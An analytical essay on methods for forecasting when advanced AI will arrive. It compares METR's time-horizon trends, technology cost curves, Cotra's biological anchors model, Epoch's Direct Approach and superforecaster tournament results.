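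Chess also shows how a threshold can fail. MIRI wanted a measure on which progress was predictable enough to extrapolate and a given level would reliably mean that human-level AI had arrived. Chess met the first condition. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought it also met the second, and wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Programs later reached that strength but could only play chess, so someone who correctly predicted in 1976 when they would reach it could still have been wrong by decades about when human-level AI would arrive.

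Measuring progress in computer chess by hardware would have caused a different problem, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of play falls as software improves. Deep Blue used about 1.5 trillion instructions a second. Six years later, Deep Junior played at champion level with a hundredth as much because the algorithms had improved. A forecaster who states a threshold in computing power therefore has to project the software trend as well.

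### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind for today's AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives the systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times paid professionals on the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. For each AI system, METR then fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

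The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose own model uses these horizons, has called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that publicly available systems had reached horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier measurements, for 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. The table shows how long horizons would take to reach a working month or a working year at each rate.

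| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

For the working year, the two rates give dates 21 months apart. The formula doesn't determine which rate to use. An expert should use the faster one if they think the recent acceleration will last, and expect something closer to the slower one if they think it came from a temporary boost.

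Mistakes about the present level matter less. METR usually times several people on a task and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, and an ordinary mean would be about 25% higher. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but even that is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate.

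In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% whichever assumptions ErnestScribbler varied. One untested source of bias is that METR's stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and recent systems have improved faster than the graph shows.

Changing the tasks has had a larger effect. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, although the AI systems were the same. This revision alone brings the forecast date forward by four months over the 6.2 doublings needed to reach a working year.

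METR also began to run out of tasks that were hard enough. In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues say that leading AI tests often stop being useful within two years because systems score near the top. In March, METR (2026) explained that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had just cut its horizon estimates for recent systems by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

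Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asks whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. He re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time people need. It hardly rises between two and thirty minutes, so going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Systems would seem to improve unusually fast across that range even if research proceeded at its usual pace. Elsewhere the relation is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as extrapolation requires, but forecasting a time horizon of 2,000 hours means assuming that the line stays straight far beyond most of the tasks anyone has timed.

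### A forecast revised after seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, used such a trend in a January 2026 forecast, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. As she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

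In February METR estimated that a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The system solved 14 of those at least some of the time. AI agents had also produced a working C compiler and other large programs from precise specifications. By early March, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

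METR's November figure of 27 hours is closer to her January forecast than to her March one. The comparison is rough, because METR had introduced harder tasks by then and she was forecasting for tasks like the old ones. If the November figure is a fair guide, only the smaller of her two adjustments to the trend helped. Both were reasonable when she made them, and the second followed a measurement whose interval covered a twelvefold range, equivalent to 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

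### What a month-long horizon would mean

The table's dates are only as useful as its thresholds, and METR's own cautions count against the usual reading of those thresholds. People who extend the trend to a working month or year usually assume that an AI system with such a horizon could do most of what a skilled employee does. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) warned that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where its mistakes are costly or hard to detect. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take a person longer to fix.

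METR also designs the tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, more so than the work in most jobs. A new hire or freelancer could therefore finish a two-hour task in two hours. A long-standing employee who knows the project might need much less time, so the horizon is weak evidence of whether an AI could match that person.

A computer can also check the answers to most of the tasks. AI companies can train systems on such problems by letting them make many attempts and rewarding the correct ones. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, and the group cautioned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

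METR tested some of those other abilities for its November report. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If human-level AI requires this kind of judgement, the software horizon could reach 2,000 hours well before such AI arrives.

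*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a bolder criticism. It compares horizons estimated on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI's work inside their own companies, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same system and 41 times Google's.

A constant gap of 33 times would leave the method usable. It amounts to five doublings, so it would delay each date by 18 months at the current rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, and if that continues, the doubling time is wrong for real work. Four months is a short period from which to conclude this, and Naam estimated the METR horizons from an index of other tests. He also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may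 have been impossible. This objection has some merit, because if a quarter of the tasks people set were impossible, no AI could succeed on more than 75% of them.

Cotra, by contrast, suggests that a year-long threshold may be too high. A year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, so it is easier to divide among several people than the debugging of one program. If so, AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some planning and others carrying out the parts. She doubts this would work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing six months' work cleanly might take two months. Still, if she is even partly right, the last few doublings in task length before 2,000 hours matter much less than the first few.

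So there are plausible reasons for putting the threshold well below a working year or far above it, and no level of the measure is known to coincide with human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues suggest the more modest use of treating multi-week software projects completed by AI alone as a signal that planners who expect a long wait should reconsider. A measure can serve that purpose without meeting MIRI's second condition.

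### How far cost trends miss

The most thorough research on whether trends last concerns the costs of ordinary products. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for technologies from transistors to beer. They then ran hindcasts, extending the trend from various past dates using only the data available by then and comparing the forecast with what happened.

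Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and nₜ is a random shock. K, the standard deviation of the shocks, measures how erratic the cost is. For solar panels, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15, so the cost falls by about 10% in an average year, but a 5% rise is not unusual.

If the cost ends this year 15% above its trend, a forecaster using a straight line fitted to the data expects it to return to the line next year, while one using the random walk applies the usual decline to the new, higher cost. Shocks therefore accumulate in the random walk, and its forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach.

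To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value of y and add τ times the average of the past m yearly changes. The result can be wrong because new shocks will occur and because m years of data give only an estimate of the drift. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. This term shrinks as the forecaster gathers more data. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well. Taking the square root gives a typical error, in multiples of one year's usual fluctuation.

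| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Dividing these errors in cost by the drift converts them into errors in a date. With 16 past changes, a ten-year forecast for solar panels has a typical error of 4.3 × 0.15, or 0.65, which is six and a half years of progress at 0.10 a year. Transistors have larger shocks (K is 0.24) but improve five times as fast, so their error is only about two years. A forecaster who knows the right measure and threshold can still miss the date by several years.

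The hindcasts covered 53 technologies and 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only six years of data. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to correlated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a term that links each shock to the one before, and the predicted errors then matched the real ones. They chose the strength of that link to produce the match, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. However, the same strength fit forecasts of every length from one year to 20, which was not guaranteed.

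They then forecast the price of solar panels in 2030, starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013. The median forecast is about $0.15, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. Without the link between shocks, the formula gives between 1% and 2%, so ignoring runs of good and bad years would have made the forecaster too confident.

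The selection of technologies makes the results look better than a real forecaster could expect. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would be on the final list. The hindcasts therefore show how well trends continue among technologies that kept improving overall.

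Forecasters can also plot a technology's cost against cumulative production instead of time. Under Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of production costs, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested this and several other rules on nearly the same data. According to Farmer and Lafond, Wright's law and Moore's law roughly tied for first place.

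Moore's law, which ties falling costs to time, and Wright's law, which ties them to cumulative production, are hard to tell apart while production grows at a steady rate, because each year then brings the same number of doublings. Their forecasts diverge if production slows, since Wright's law implies that costs will then fall more slowly too. Someone forecasting AI faces the same choice between projecting progress from time and projecting it from the resources that go into it. If progress and resources have both grown steadily, a good fit to past data will not show which method is right.

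### Experts against cost curves

The most direct comparison of expert and model forecasts comes from energy. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng and colleagues (2021) used experts' earlier estimates of the future costs of six technologies. They also made forecasts from past dates with simple models, some based on time and others on production, and compared both sets of forecasts with the costs observed in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. Both sets underestimated progress in almost every case.

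This is good evidence that simple models can beat experts at forecasting a cost. It is weaker evidence for Muehlhauser's suggestion, because nobody tested experts who had seen the models' output. An expert who copied the model's forecast would have improved. Averaging the two forecasts would have helped less, because both were too high and their errors would not have cancelled out.

The six technologies are also not six independent tests. Meng and colleagues thought that policies and market forces across the energy sector had probably caused the unexpectedly fast progress, so one shared surprise could have affected all six. In a decade with less support for clean energy, the models might have overestimated progress instead. In Farmer and Lafond's larger collection of technologies, progress over the longest periods was slightly slower than predicted.

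Farmer and Lafond give further examples of expert error, including forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States, which were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They suggest that vested interests and a tendency to follow colleagues may be reasons for such errors. Companies selling reactors, for instance, had little reason to forecast high costs. A model with a published formula is harder to bias in this way, though whoever builds it still chooses the data. Farmer and Lafond recommend using such models alongside expert judgment, not as a replacement for it.

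One of their own asides shows what can happen when a forecaster extends a trend without the tests. They noted that if solar energy kept growing at the same rate, it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050. With 2027 weeks away, solar still supplies well under a tenth of the world's energy. A market share can't keep growing exponentially, because it can't exceed 100% and its growth usually slows long before that. Costs have no such ceiling, which is one reason a method that works for costs may fail for quantities.

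Broader comparisons agree with the energy study. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, cites a 2012 review by Mullins, which found that quantitative forecasts of technology generally did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts better than long-range ones. The first result is encouraging for models, but quantitative forecasts may have done better because people are more likely to make them about technologies with good data, which may be easier to predict by any method. The second result is a reason for caution about forecasting AI decades ahead.

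According to MIRI, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a large collection of pundits' political predictions and found that simple trend extrapolation was hard to beat. An expert who predicts a departure from a well-established trend therefore needs a specific reason, such as a physical limit or a planned change in spending.

### From costs to AI

Most of this evidence concerns the cost of something that already exists. A dollar per watt means the same thing in 1980 and 2013, and anyone can tell when solar power has become cheaper than coal. Even so, Farmer and Lafond had trouble with television sets, which improved so much that prices from different years were not for the same product. Correcting for quality across their whole collection of technologies would have taken too much work. AI forecasts have to predict quality itself, and the measures of it must be replaced every few years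 because systems become too capable for the old ones.

The hindcasts also tested only whether a number would continue its past trend, not when a new ability would first appear. Forecasting when AI's horizon on METR's software tasks will reach 167 hours resembles the problems Farmer and Lafond tested. To forecast when AI will match people at most intellectual work, a forecaster also needs a claim about how that horizon relates to such work, and cost curves cannot test that claim.

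Even the first question may be harder to answer for AI than for most products. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The size of the shocks, K, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, improved by 0.84 a year on the logarithmic scale. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months improves by 2.3 a year on that scale, nearly three times as fast.

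If the same relation held at that speed, a forecaster with seven years of data would have a typical error of about a year and a half of progress when forecasting two years ahead. That is almost as large as the gap between the two dates the table gives for a working year. The relation may not hold so far outside the data, and METR's graph has looked smoother than this implies. Still, a range of a few months around a two-year forecast would be narrower than the history of other technologies supports.

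The results apply most directly to the price of computing, which has a natural unit and a long record. Transistors, memory chips and hard drives were all among the 53 technologies. Sarma and colleagues also list computing trends among the inputs to AI forecasts that have real predictive value. A forecaster who relies on these trends has a steadier trend to extend but faces the problem Vinge acknowledged, that the price of computing gives a date for advanced AI only when combined with an estimate of how much computing it needs.

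## Estimating the computing power that advanced AI needs

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt at that estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while she worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She compared AI with the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, then forecast when a single project could afford it.

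She defined "transformative AI" as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured this as economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. AI could have that effect by working alongside people, so it would not need to outperform them at every task. Her model measures computing by the number of arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them.

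### Six comparisons with biology

Cotra did not know which biological quantity was the right comparison, so she chose six "anchors" and gave each a probability of being roughly right. The table gives her median estimates of the computing power needed for training with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Assumption | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles what a brain does from birth to age 32, with an allowance for cruder methods | 10²⁸ | 5% |
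| Short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The system has brain-like processing but only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
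| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing in animal brains since neurons appeared | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even evolution's total is too little, and AI does not arrive this century | not estimated | 10% |

The three horizon anchors have 65% of the weight and share a formula:

training operations = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumed that AI would need ten times as many. She estimated from existing networks that such a system would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. She then used experiments on smaller networks to estimate how many examples training it would require. For the short-horizon anchor, the total is roughly 10³¹ operations (10¹⁶ operations a second × 32 seconds per example × about 3 × 10¹³ examples).

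The "seconds per example", which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. A system learning to predict the next word finds out almost at once. One learning how to master unfamiliar skills might need months of experience for each example. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity, which describes a system after training.)

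Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. In one calculation, she supposed that a fixed share of training could go to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. A share of 80% gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, while 20% gives 4.4 years. The longer horizon requires about 150,000 times as much computing, and she had no measurement that could show which was closer to the truth.

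For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied three rough numbers to get 10⁴¹ operations. She assumed that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed 10⁴ operations a second. She thought engineers could probably use less computing than evolution did, since the game-playing system AlphaStar had used less in training than evolution used in one second.

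Cotra could test some anchors against what companies had already done. The lifetime anchor starts from the operations a brain performs by age 32, about 10²⁴, which she multiplied by a thousand because AI systems need far more experience than people. Even so, it implied a large chance that some company could have trained transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion. No company had, so she ruled out everything below 10²³ operations and partly discounted amounts up to 10²⁷. The genome anchor implied that $2.25 million might be enough to train a system that learns new video games as quickly as people do, but researchers had tried to build one and failed.

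### From a requirement to a probability for each year

Estimating when a project could afford this much computing requires three more forecasts. Cotra expected the computing power that a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed roughly every two to three years. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that she assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and reasoned from the cash and borrowing power of large technology companies that one might cost $100 billion in 2040. She capped later spending at 1% of the largest country's economy, using the Manhattan and Apollo projects as a guide.

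A calculation for 2040 illustrates how hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress combine. Suppose a dollar buys 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations in 2025, as Cotra estimated in 2022. If that number doubles six times by 2040, a dollar will buy 64 times as many, and $100 billion will buy about 2.4 × 10³¹. If better algorithms have also halved the number of operations needed every three years since 2020, those operations will achieve about as much as 2.4 × 10³³ would have with 2020 algorithms, roughly a hundred times as many. This adjusted total is called effective compute.

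That is more than the medians for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, whose weights add up to 25%, and slightly less than the median for the genome anchor. If each anchor were a single number, the chance of affording transformative AI by 2040 would be 25%. Cotra's model gives each anchor a wide probability distribution, so parts of the genome and medium-horizon anchors also add to the chance, and the probability rises smoothly from year to year.

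Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's report, gives the results as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These are the chances that a project could afford the necessary computing, not quite the chances that the AI will exist. Cotra thought the figures were probably too high for the next few years, when shortages of data or slow testing could cause delays. She thought they were too low for late in the century, when researchers might have found another route. Her own median estimate was 2050.

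The growth rates have a large effect on the date. Suppose, again for illustration, that the requirement was ten orders of magnitude above what a project could manage in 2020. If computing power per dollar and spending each double every 2.5 years and algorithmic efficiency doubles every three, effective compute grows by about 0.33 orders of magnitude a year, so closing the gap takes 30 years and the AI arrives in 2050. At 1.1 orders a year, it takes nine years and the AI arrives in 2029.

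### The inputs checked against events

Some of the model's inputs are quantities that people can measure, while others are judgements that nobody can check until transformative AI arrives.

| Input | Basis in 2020 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | Past prices | Growth rate about right, starting level too pessimistic |
| Spending on training | Past costs and company finances | Growth rate about right |
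| Algorithmic progress | Mostly one study of image recognition | Much faster than forecast |
| Brain's operations per second | Indirect estimates | No direct check |
| Effective horizon | Judgement | Unknown |
| Weights on the anchors | Judgement | Unknown |

Scott Alexander assessed the measurable inputs in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using figures that John Crox had assembled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra's inputs had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. That is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, close to the faster rate in the example. (Her 3.6-fold rate is itself above a third of an order a year, probably because she expected spending to rise especially fast until 2025.)

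Most of the error comes from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year. In the example with ten orders of magnitude, changing this input alone moves the date from 2050 to about 2034.

Cotra's main evidence on how fast algorithms improve was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019. The latest needed 44 times less computing than the earliest to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two or three years. She argued that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like image recognition, but not yet at transformative AI. The argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold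 with the task and is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition. Cotra also said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

The error was hard to see in the model's output because Cotra entered the growth rates as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out that this made the model overconfident. The 8% chance by 2030 reflected uncertainty about the computing requirement, which ranged from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations, but not the possibility that algorithms would improve by 200% a year. If Cotra had entered a range for each growth rate, a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, would have included such cases.

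In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that she had overestimated the cost of computing. She had assumed an older chip, rented at public rates and running at a third of its capacity. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful, and large companies paid two to three times less and used about half of a chip's capacity. Together these corrections come to nearly a factor of ten, or about three years at her original growth rate. She also loosened her definition of "transformative", so part of the ten-year shift came from a change in the question. Readers of the update asked why she still assumed that algorithms doubled in efficiency only every 2.5 years when newer data suggested they did so every year.

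None of this refutes the 2050 median, since transformative AI has not arrived, but the lifetime anchor now looks weaker. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year through 2026, it has risen by about six orders of magnitude since 2020, to roughly 10²⁹. That is above the lifetime anchor's median, yet the world economy is not growing by 30% a year. At the same rate, effective compute will pass the short-horizon median in about two years.

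### What a brain can tell a forecaster

Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher, rejected the method altogether. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, he did not trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find one first.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report does not make, either about how AI will develop or about how closely a forecast should follow its compute estimates. Cotra had allowed for other routes to advanced AI. *Grokking bioanchors* suggests treating the date for training one huge system as a soft upper limit, because this is an unusually brute-force way to build AI. Treating the date as a limit defends the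 model but weakens the case for using its median as a best guess. If other routes can only make the date earlier, the best guess should be earlier than the model's output, as Yudkowsky said.

So far Yudkowsky looks right that 2050 was too late, but wrong about the reason. Alexander finds that no new approach has displaced the one Cotra assumed and that progress has mostly come from more computing and better algorithms. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing transformative AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Her documented error is in her estimate of algorithmic progress. It is too early to say whether she also got the computing requirement seriously wrong, because nobody has built transformative AI and found out how much computing it took.

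A 2022 discovery made it clearer why the comparison with brains is difficult. Researchers at DeepMind found that networks make the best use of computing when training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra had assumed that data grows more slowly. If AI must have as many parameters as her model assumed, it therefore needs more data and more computing. But a commenter on her update drew the opposite conclusion. Brains would need a longer life to get more data, so they may have grown larger to make up for limited experience. A much smaller AI with more training data might then match them. The finding could therefore move the forecast date either way, depending on which feature of the brain the forecaster copies.

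Earlier forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a mixed record. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match people in 2010, then changed this to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. The project calls this record surprisingly good compared with what other people probably expected at the time, but Moravec's first date was wrong and the other dates have not yet arrived. The project no longer estimates the requirement from the brain and instead extends METR's time horizons.

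### How much the weights matter

The anchors' weights can be criticised as arbitrary, and Cotra said that other people might reasonably choose different ones. Alexander defends them by arguing that they hardly affect the central date. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and a model with only the middle one gives almost the same answer. He admits that this may have been luck.

The defence is weaker for early dates. The chance of advanced AI by 2030 comes mostly from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so removing them would greatly reduce that chance even if the median stayed the same.

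The weights also matter more when growth is slow. The short- and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 21 years to cross at a third of an order of magnitude a year but less than seven years at the growth rate since 2020.

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, questioned its "ecumenical" approach of including so many anchors. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* mentions averaging the estimates instead, with more weight on the more precise ones. For two equally uncertain anchors at 10³¹ and 10³⁸, this gives a single, narrower peak halfway between them, near 3 × 10³⁴. Cotra's method keeps both peaks, which is the better choice because her anchors are mostly rival accounts of how training will work, and if one of them is right the others are wrong. Averaging would make sense if the anchors were noisy measurements of one quantity.

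Experts also use judgement when they choose a model, and one who considers only Cotra's would miss how much the models disagree. For a review of AI timelines, Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted five models, and they gave Cotra's half of the total weight. Her model gave a 47% chance of advanced AI by 2050, while the other four gave between 8% and 25%. One of those four, called semi-informative priors, gave 11%, which it estimated without reference to the brain, from the decades in which researchers have tried and failed.

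### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI released its own model, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. Like Cotra's model, it separates the computing power that AI needs from the computing power that a project can afford, but it estimates the need from scaling laws instead of biology. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to existing AI systems, that relates their performance to the computing power and data used to train them. Extending the curve gives an estimate of how much computing power AI would need to perform a transformative task as well as people do.

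This method uses measurements of AI instead of a comparison between brains and computers. The forecaster still has to assume that the curve continues far beyond the data and decide what performance is enough. With Epoch's default inputs, which mostly extend past trends, the median arrival date was 2036 and the chance of arrival by 2050 was 70%. Much of the difference from Cotra's median of 2050 comes from newer data on spending and algorithms, so the difference doesn't show how much the change of method matters.

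### Tournament forecasts in both models

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closest to testing how experts' own beliefs compare with a model's output. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament with 89 experts on various global risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a top record in earlier forecasting contests. They answered questions about AI's arrival and about computing prices, spending and algorithms. The institute later put the answers on the last three topics into Cotra's model. The table compares her inputs with the superforecasters' medians.

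| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Years for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

Spending made the most difference. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, and doubling every 8.4 years brings that to only about $300 million in 2050. Hadshar notes that many forecasters started from current costs and multiplied them by a modest amount, while Cotra worked backwards from what companies could afford. Epoch AI put the most expensive run at about $60 million by 2023, already above the superforecasters' figure for 2024. The superforecasters did better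 than Cotra on algorithms, though their question was only about image recognition.

In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar compared the dates that these inputs imply with the answers the superforecasters gave when asked directly. Hadshar also ran the superforecasters' spending and algorithm forecasts through the Direct Approach. The last two rows come from a survey held just after the tournament.

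| Superforecasters' forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with their inputs | 3% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Direct Approach with their inputs | – | 38% | 53% | 66% |
| Asked directly: the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 20.5% | – | 74.8% |
| Asked directly: cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has a comparable effect | – | – | 13% | – |
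| Asked directly: world output exceeds its previous peak by over 15% in a year | – | – | 3.75% | 3% |

Forecasts of when Bostrom would recognise an AI as general roughly match the output of Cotra's model, with almost identical probabilities for 2050 and a higher one than the model's for 2100. But the questions are different, since Bostrom could recognise an AI as general before it had much effect on the economy. When the survey asked about economic growth, the probability forecast for 2070 was about a ninth of the one from Cotra's model and a fourteenth of the one from the Direct Approach. There was a similar gap for the experts, whose answers gave a probability of 65% by 2070 through the Direct Approach and 16% when they were asked directly.

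Differing definitions explain some of this gap. Both models estimate when AI becomes feasible, whereas the survey question was about growth, which regulation or slow adoption could delay. But the survey's threshold of 15% growth in a single year is lower than the 30% that Cotra pictured, which should have made the direct answers higher.

The models may also be wrong, or may not reflect what the forecasters believed. The forecasters supplied only a few of the inputs, and Cotra's model still used her estimate of the computing required. Hadshar thinks the forecasters would probably not have accepted the model's assumptions. A forecaster who thinks that computing alone will never produce transformative AI can consistently expect cheap computing and still give 3.75%.

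But the forecasters were also inconsistent, and the table's last row shows this without any model. Their median probability of very fast growth was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The survey reports 78 superforecasters for each question. If the same 78 people answered both, at least one of them must have given a lower probability for the later year. The experts' median fell further, from 16% to 10%.

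The institute made the calculations after the tournament, so this exercise did not test whether seeing such conflicts helps an expert. A forecaster who had seen the result might have moved from 3.75% towards 35%, questioned the computing requirement, or realised that $300 million was a low estimate for 2050.

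## Simulating AI research that speeds itself up

In both Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, the forecaster sets the pace of algorithmic progress in advance, and AI cannot change it later in the forecast. Yet researchers at AI companies already report that AI speeds up their work. Some forecasters have therefore built models with a feedback loop, in which AI does part of the research, progress quickens, and the resulting better AI does more of the research.

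Suppose a project consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and AI can do some of them instantly. If it does 20% of them, people can concentrate on the other 80%, and the project moves 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it moves twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast. In practice the gain is smaller, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and because experiments need computers, which extra AI labour doesn't supply.

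### Davidson's model and GATE

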